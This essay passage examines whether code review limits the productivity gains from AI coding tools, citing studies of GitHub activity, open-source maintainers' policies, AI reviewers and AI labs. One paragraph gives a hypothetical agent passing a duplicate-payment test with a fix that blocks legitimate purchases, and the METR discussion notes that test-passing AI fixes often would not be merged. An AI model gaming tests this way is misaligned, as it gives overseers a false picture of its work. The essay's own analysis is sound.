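In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They estimated the effects of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone. Together these raised the number of commits by about 180%, but the number of projects developers worked on by only 50% and the number of releases, which get changes to users, by 30%.

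The comparison slightly overstates the gap because the figure for commits includes the effect of agents that work alone, while the figure for releases leaves them out because they cannot publish one. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%, still far more than the 30% for releases.

To explain the gap, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with human work. They fitted the model to the results for autocomplete. If one stage's output grows by a factor A and people put no more work into the next stage, the next stage's output grows by a factor

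G = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Autocomplete led developers to change 3.28 times as many lines of code (A = 3.28). The formula then gives G ≈ 1.55, which predicts a 55% rise in the number of files they changed. The actual rise was 51%. However large A becomes, G never exceeds 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, because the unchanged human work limits it, as in Amdahl's law.

Demirer and colleagues describe this human work as "review, coordination, and design decisions", and their model does not show how much of it is review. They also did not measure how long reviews took or how many pull requests reviewers turned down. With supervised agents, commits rose by 109%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. These results suggest that about half of the drop from 109% to 20% happens before anyone opens a pull request for review.

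Some of the remaining drop may not be a loss, because a project that releases monthly can put twice as many changes into each release without releasing more often. Many public repositories also have only one developer each, with no reviewer to wait for, so review could matter more in companies' private code, which the main results do not cover.

Too little testing or demand could also explain part of the gap. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but new apps as a group received no more ratings in their first three months than before. The share with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. Developers may have skipped the testing and polishing that make an app worth using, or users may have had no time for more apps. Demirer and colleagues could not tell which, but delays in code review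 cannot explain why people didn't use these apps, because they had already been published.

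## Can submission limits and AI reviewers reduce the load?

Some engineers accept that reading code takes time but say it doesn't have to slow development. They blame review queues on habits that formed when code took more work to write. Maintainers felt they owed every pull request a considered reply, and people read through changes that a machine could have checked first. They say a project can instead turn away most pull requests from strangers and run tests and AI reviewers on the rest. The company studied by He and colleagues merged many changes that no person had reviewed, and the share it later reversed did not rise.

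Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal windows. He "religiously" runs AI reviewers from Anthropic and OpenAI before he reads a contributor's code line by line. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that these reviewers find "genuine architectural flaws, subtle API breakage, rare side effects" and other problems that would take him hours to trace by hand.

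### Admitting fewer pull requests

Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Andrew Lamb (2026) explains how DataFusion's maintainers responded in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*.

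Lamb used to treat contributors the way he would want to be treated. He thought anyone who had learned the project well enough to propose a change had shown commitment and deserved a proper review. He now believes that most new pull requests come from short prompts to coding agents, and that their senders have probably read little of the result, so he tries to match his effort to theirs.

The project limited contributors who can't change its code directly to three open pull requests each, not counting drafts. It also asked agents to submit work only under meaningful human oversight. Lamb uses a script to identify prolific authors who seem to put little effort into each change. Maintainers now close pull requests much sooner when the sender ignores their comments or pastes in an agent's unedited reply. The project also moved its CI tests to contributors' own copies of the code, where the tests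 use the contributors' GitHub allowance.

The last change cut the time to run CI jobs to minutes. On the worst days, jobs had taken more than seven hours to start. But the number of open pull requests is still climbing, and Lamb does not expect that to change. A limit per account cannot cap the total while new accounts keep arriving, since 200 people with three pull requests each can fill a queue with 600. The queue might have grown faster without the limit, but Lamb has no comparison that would show it. A long queue is also less of a burden on maintainers once they stop feeling obliged to answer everything in it.

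GitHub (2026) made similar limits available to projects on its site in June. In August, it let organisations apply one limit to all their projects (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Pull requests that an AI agent opens for someone count towards that person's limit, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, Nicholas Tindle of the AutoGPT project says the feature has "helped us want to review pull requests again". Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, says enthusiastic users were sending many near-identical changes even before AI made the problem worse.

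GitHub chose these testimonials and gives no figures for queues or reviewing time. Raskin and colleagues' monthly counts of slop pull requests show no obvious drop after the launch, though perhaps few of those projects were using the limits yet. GitHub concedes that per-project limits don't stop someone from sending changes to hundreds of projects, and is exploring ways to catch people who do this.

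GitHub also cites the growth in merged pull requests as evidence. Developers merged about 25 million across the site in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month. That shows how much more code people are producing, but these are accepted changes. If reviewers were an absolute limit, the number could have grown 3.6-fold only if the number of reviewers grew with it, each reviewer got faster, or many changes were merged with little or no review.

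### What newcomers lose

A limit of three hardly affects genuine newcomers, because few beginners have a fourth change ready. Ranking people by their history affects them more. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb gives priority to people who use the software, to earlier contributors, to changes that other contributors have approved, and to accounts more than a year old with a reasonable record elsewhere. A student with a correct fix and a new account would wait behind all of these. GitHub plans to let projects lift their limits automatically for people with older accounts or a previously merged change.

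Lamb admits that this creates a chicken-and-egg problem, but he trusts motivated people to find a way in. He accepts the problem because newcomers were already taking up so much of his time that regular contributors often waited weeks for a review, and larger projects, such as work on how DataFusion orders the steps of a query, progressed more slowly than he wanted.

Rahman and colleagues cite an estimate that the merge rate of one-time contributors is 18% lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions. Either their changes got worse or maintainers became stricter with them, and the merge rate doesn't show which. The 239 practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed said they would judge a newcomer more by their participation in the review than by their profile. That is fairer than judging by account age, but it takes up the reviewer's time. Lamb also often gets what look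 like unedited AI answers to his comments within minutes.

Turning newcomers away saves reviewing time now, but it may also leave a project with fewer reviewers in a few years. Lamb says DataFusion lacks reviewers who understand the system, and such people usually start as newcomers. He used to put newcomers first, partly because he saw helping them learn as an investment.

Rules about how someone wrote the code can also keep out experienced people. De Icaza offered a small, tested bug fix to Godot, a game engine, and said he had used AI. The project rejected it under its AI policy. His team has 60 to 80 such improvements and can keep them in its own copy of Godot. He objects that these rules punish people who disclose their tools and reward those who stay quiet. Most projects are less strict. According to a count that Rahman and colleagues cite, 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on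 GitHub had AI policies, and 78% of those allowed AI-assisted contributions, usually if a person was involved.

### Letting tests go first

curl uses about 200 CI jobs to test pull requests automatically and keep bad ones away from its maintainers, Stenberg wrote in January 2026. A machine can test a proposed change, but a person had to read and refute the reports of invented vulnerabilities.

Other projects may not be able to copy this, because curl's developers have been adding tests and checks for decades. Tests would have stopped few of the pull requests that maintainers elsewhere labelled as slop, since very few of those failed to build.

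A test checks only the cases that somebody thought to include. Suppose an agent has to fix an online shop that charges some customers twice. The test submits the same order twice and checks that only one payment goes through. The agent could pass by blocking any second payment of the same amount within an hour, but then a customer who wanted to buy a second, identical present in that hour could not pay for it. Every test would pass, although someone who knows the shop would see the problem at once.

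METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how often maintainers would turn down code that passes its tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, in which automated tests decide whether a fix counts. Four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know which fixes were AI-written.

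Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. METR treated that rate as the best achievable score, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 34 / 68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not solve the original problem.

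The 68% figure also supports the case for automation, because it means maintainers sent back about a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged. An AI reviewer could match their consistency without being perfect. METR adds that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and that better prompting could probably fix many of the faults. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and current models would probably do better.

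AI models may still improve faster at passing tests than at writing code worth merging. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains why. Developers train models partly by rewarding success, which is easy when a program can check the answer and hard when success is a matter of judgement. In the maintainer study, the rate at which maintainers accepted code rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. But that gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

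### What AI reviewers add

AI reviewers can look for problems that no test covers. Curl uses two, GitHub's Copilot and Augment Code, on pull requests. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg writes that these tools help the curl team but don't replace it, and that the project would merge worse code without them.

In *A human in control* (2026), Stenberg says people are better than AI reviewers at keeping a change consistent with the program's design. But in a complicated change, he says, an AI reviewer often finds another issue or two after people can find nothing more, and these are usually worth fixing. He also wants to keep reading changes because he learns how curl works from them, which he thinks helps him make decisions and find bugs. At curl, then, AI reviewers improve the code, but people still read it and now have to deal with the tools' comments as well.

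Xu, Medappa and Tunc looked for the same effect across many projects in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). GitHub released Copilot's reviewer in February 2025, and maintainers started using it at different times. The researchers followed 2,591 maintainers of Python projects for two years, including 689 who used it. They compared the change in each user's workload with the change over the same months for maintainers who had not started using it.

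Maintainers who adopted Copilot as a reviewer then handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. People sent more pull requests in the first month but soon sent fewer than in the comparison group, while the number from bot accounts kept rising. People's pull requests also added about 14% fewer lines. At any given time, maintainers were about 4% more likely to merge a person's pull request if Copilot had reviewed it, but 21.5% less likely to merge a bot's.

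Xu and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers speed up review but increase the total burden, because quick, predictable feedback encourages more submissions. If they are right, halving the time per change would not halve the work. The effect was small in absolute terms, though, because a typical maintainer in the sample handled only one or two pull requests a month. A 10% increase might mean one extra every few months. Maintainers also chose when to start using the tool, and some may have started because they expected to be busy.

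The result for bots is weak evidence about AI agents. Most of the bots follow fixed rules, such as updating the outside libraries a program uses, and AI agents' accounts opened only 1.7% of all the pull requests. The researchers counted AI-generated code as a person's if that person submitted it from their own account. They also compared the bots' pull requests with all those that Copilot had not reviewed, including people's, so bots' pull requests may wait longer whether or not Copilot reviews them.

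### Whether anyone needs the change

Lamb often sees AI-generated code that is "correct" but fixes the wrong problem, fixes one that nobody has, or treats a symptom and leaves the cause. He acknowledges that people often write such code too. De Icaza saw the same faults in early AI patches to SwiftTerm and judged the patches not worth merging. He says they have improved over the past year and are now mostly "in the right ballpark". He estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he gets now involve AI, and he is grateful for them because users who once sent only a bug report now send a proposed fix.

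The two maintainers seem to have different kinds of contributors, which may be part of why they differ. Better models can't fully explain the difference, since both were writing in late 2026. De Icaza assumes that everyone who sends him a change ran into the problem while using his library, while Lamb suspects that many of the changes he receives come from people who told an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects. An AI reviewer can trace the side effects of a change in either project, but it can't determine whether anybody needed the change without being given that information. Lamb puts actual users first for this reason, so he would probably welcome most of what de Icaza receives.

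Lamb also finds that some maintainers now seem to approve changes only because an agent has approved them. He has started checking approved pull requests before anyone merges them, and asks for changes far more often. One pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines of tests and code to 191 before DataFusion merged it. Several people also sent patches for how DataFusion handles nested queries. Each patch added a special case for some new query and introduced bugs that gave wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and are working on a general design. A human or AI reviewer who looked at one patch at a time could easily have approved them all.

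De Icaza does not want to hand over such decisions either. He considers it his job as maintainer to decide what goes into the library. AI reviewers save him time finding what is wrong with a change, and he pays for them himself. He concedes that his approach would be hard to scale at a project where a few maintainers are already overstretched.

### AI laboratories

Automated review should be most likely to work at AI laboratories, because they have the best models and receive few unsolicited contributions. Whether it works there also affects how much AI can speed up AI research, since researchers who must check everything their agents produce will gain less from faster agents.

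Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This doesn't show that review is the bottleneck, because a person who steers an agent may be choosing what to build or correcting the agent partway through, before there is anything to review. Google DeepMind would have to publish waiting times, like those He and colleagues obtained from the company they studied, to show that finished code is waiting for reviewers.

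People contribute some judgement that the models still lack. In METR's November 2026 tests, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Extra reviewing would not fix this, because the models failed to produce good work in the first place.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed, without help, research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents' success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. These figures don't measure how long researchers spend checking the agents' work, but they show why checking could come to matter more.

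Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and she does the task herself whenever the agent fails. With a success rate of 46%, she spends on average

0.5 + (1 − 0.46) × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours,

and about a quarter of that is checking. With a success rate of 25% she spends 2.75 hours, of which checking is 18%. At 79% she spends only 1.13 hours, but checking is now 44% of it. As agents improve, she saves more time overall, while checking makes up more of the work she has left. She could then save most by checking faster or less often, but at 79% an unchecked result would still be wrong about one time in five.
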